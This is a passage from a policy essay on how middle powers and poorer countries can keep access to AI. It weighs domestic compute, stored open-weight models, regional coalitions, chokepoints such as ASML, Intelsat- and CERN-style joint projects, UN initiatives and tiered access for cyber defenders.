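Training a frontier model is not among the options listed here, because the frontier keeps advancing. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today might cost about $125 million in two years. But if the cost of training a frontier model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, the best model would by then cost between $4 billion and $12 billion. A determined state can always build a model as good as the previous year's best,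 but its opponents may already have a better one.

Britain is buying most of what the table lists. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws about 25 to 35 times as much.

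Domestic data centres don't remove American influence. CNAS found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. But if Washington stopped chip sales, a ministry running an open model on its own machines would have years to replace them. Users of Fable 5 had only hours to find another model.

### Open weights as insurance

Countries also need models to run in those data centres. On 24 April 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro and V4-Flash under a permissive licence. The think tank ORF Middle East describes the release as part of a Chinese "counter-offer". Chatham House thinks a middle power would be significantly better off relying on foreign open models than on closed ones, though it would still depend on others.

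Political decisions could also interrupt the supply of open models. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models alarmed many American companies. An association representing 179 start-up founders and companies wrote to the government in defence of such models, and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published its own statement two days later. OpenAI and Anthropic argued against this position in Washington that week. If the United States restricted these models and persuaded its allies to do the same, an ally could lose both its American model and its Chinese substitute because of decisions made in Washington.

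Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, with enough chips to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. If each cost $40,000, the 64 chips would cost about $2.6 million before networking and electricity. A whole civil service would need many more chips.

This insurance protects the AI a country already has, but not its access to future models. It is weakest in cyber defence, although routine work there, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need a frontier model.

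### A shared regional model

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that several together could preserve a real choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help bring them together.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a cheaper version of this idea, in which a coalition funds an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. The model would help keep the market competitive, limiting what American companies could charge. It would also protect the coalition's members if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

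Leicht has estimated that reaching the frontier would cost a coalition of Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others about $500 billion over four years. He thinks only such a project could guarantee them frontier AI, but he doesn't expect it to happen. The project would need around three million advanced Nvidia chips, and the US government could block their sale.

The European Union's plans are smaller. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, part of which would go to four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 2. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry. The gigafactories could run many models for European hospitals and ministries, but they would struggle to keep up with the frontier.

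### A chokepoint of one's own

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. If the United States cut the Netherlands off from AI, the Dutch could threaten to withhold these machines, which every frontier developer ultimately needs. Winter-Levy finds that this kind of leverage is useful in almost every future and most useful in the most dangerous ones. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that middle powers may fall further behind, but also predicts that the leading powers will keep depending on other countries.

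The Dutch would find it hard to carry out a threat to ban exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. American AI companies could keep using the chips they had, so a ban would first hurt chip factories, including those in Taiwan and South Korea. ASML's most advanced machines also need light sources made in California, which gives the United States leverage over the company. American pressure has already helped persuade the Dutch government to keep those machines out of China.

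Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea found other suppliers and helped its own companies make substitutes, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A chokepoint is therefore more useful for deterring another country from cutting off AI access than for retaliating afterwards.

Few countries can create such a position quickly. Taiwan's dates back to investments in the early 1980s. Leicht suggests that other countries look for work that AI will make more valuable. Even if AI becomes very good at designing robots and medicines, someone still has to make them, which could favour manufacturers in Germany, Italy and Japan, and drug producers in India.

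### Insurance without self-sufficiency

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy that combines access guarantees, domestic computing, open weights and regional projects with basic cyber security and training for specialists. They want organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open model in reserve. Organisations that run critical systems should also practise switching to the open model. If they suddenly lost access to their suppliers' models, they could then continue with a less capable one.

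Leicht's warning that self-sufficiency can deepen a country's decline is aimed mainly at protectionism, which makes companies use worse AI than their competitors do. A government can spend $100 million on a reserve system while every factory in the country uses the best American model. The danger would arise if the government then made the factories use the reserve system to justify its cost.

Two layers of the strategy can still conflict. Using suppliers from different producer states means having one American and one Chinese supplier, but an American access deal may restrict the Chinese one, as the deal with the Emirates suggests. A country may therefore have to choose between a stronger American promise of access and a stronger Chinese fallback. The promise is worth more than the fallback only if the frontier premium is large.

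### Countries with little to bargain with

Poorer countries lack most of these options. They rarely make anything essential to AI developers, and many don't have enough electricity for their own people. A few do have something to offer, such as Kenya, which is using its geothermal power to attract a data centre campus built with foreign partners. The chips and software will also be foreign.

Minerals provide less leverage than they might seem to. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports to raise the price. But Chinese companies own many of the country's largest mines, and cobalt matters much more to battery makers than to AI developers.

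Countries without frontier AI still face cyberattacks. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals disrupted much of its government with ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. Woodward and Rogoyski think a government with little money would almost certainly get more protection today by spending on basic security for critical infrastructure than by training models. Such a government could also afford to adapt a model to a neglected local language, and neighbouring countries could share a data centre to run it. Anything more would probably require help from richer countries.

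### Proposals for sharing AI

Richer countries and AI companies could share money, computing power or the use of their models. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. Companies give up little by making this promise now, because such profits may never arrive. A company that did earn them might be powerful enough to break the promise. A promise of restraint by the United States would be hard to believe for the same reason.

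Joint ownership could give other countries a firmer claim to access. In 1964 the United States, which led the West in satellites, joined other countries in creating Intelsat to own and run a worldwide communications network. An American company, Comsat, initially owned about 61 per cent, and members' shares later depended on how much they used the network. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have proposed a similar project for AGI, in which the United States would keep the leading role while its partners gained a share and some influence. The United States might accept this if its partners contributed money and essential supplies, and if joining made them less likely to build a rival project.

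Intelsat's members owned part of the organisation but did not control the rockets that launched satellites. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade Europe to develop the Ariane rocket. Partners in a joint AI developer could be in a similar position if all the chips and weights stayed in the United States.

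Other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and its members now pay according to their national income. Its annual budget of somewhat over a billion Swiss francs might pay for about one frontier model a year. CERN can share its results openly because its founding convention rules out military work, but a frontier AI laboratory would constantly have to decide which results were too dangerous to share.

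### New Delhi and the United Nations

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in favour of wider access to AI. The declaration and the accompanying charter on spreading AI are voluntary, so they don't entitle any country to AI models or chips.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called at the summit for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a single cluster of 100,000 advanced chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. The fund could pay to train many people and run many small models, but it could not support a frontier developer.

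The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026, over American opposition. The first dialogue was scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel can give poorer countries independent evidence about AI, and the dialogue lets them argue for access, but neither can make a company or government provide access.

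Doubts about how powerful AI will become may also have kept ambitions low, since a country that expects only modest progress has little reason to pay heavily for guaranteed access. At New Delhi, middle powers largely rejected the American message that superintelligence was near. Leicht writes in *The Delhi Gap* that they would explain this by pointing out that the companies spreading the message were looking for customers.

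### Wider access and dangerous uses

Sharing a powerful technology can help people who want to misuse it. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions.

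An AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software could help either the hospital or its attackers. Open weights give a country the most independence but make misuse hardest to stop. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can block criminals, but it can also cut off hospitals.

Tiered access gives trusted users stronger models, earlier or with fewer restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski want producer states to preserve access for allies' cyber security agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams even when restricting everyone else. If open models take four to seven months to match the hacking skills of closed ones, these defenders would have about that long to fix their systems before anyone could use the same abilities.

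A longer list of trusted users protects more countries but creates more chances for misuse. If each organisation on the list has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and about 87 per cent with 200. The developer could close the account once it noticed the misuse, so the harm would probably be smaller than if someone stole the model's weights.

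Published criteria would make it harder for the government that approves the list to use it as leverage. For example, they might allow the United States to cut off a user for attacking others but not to cut off a country over a trade dispute. Poorer countries would still need someone to pay for their access and train people to use the AI.
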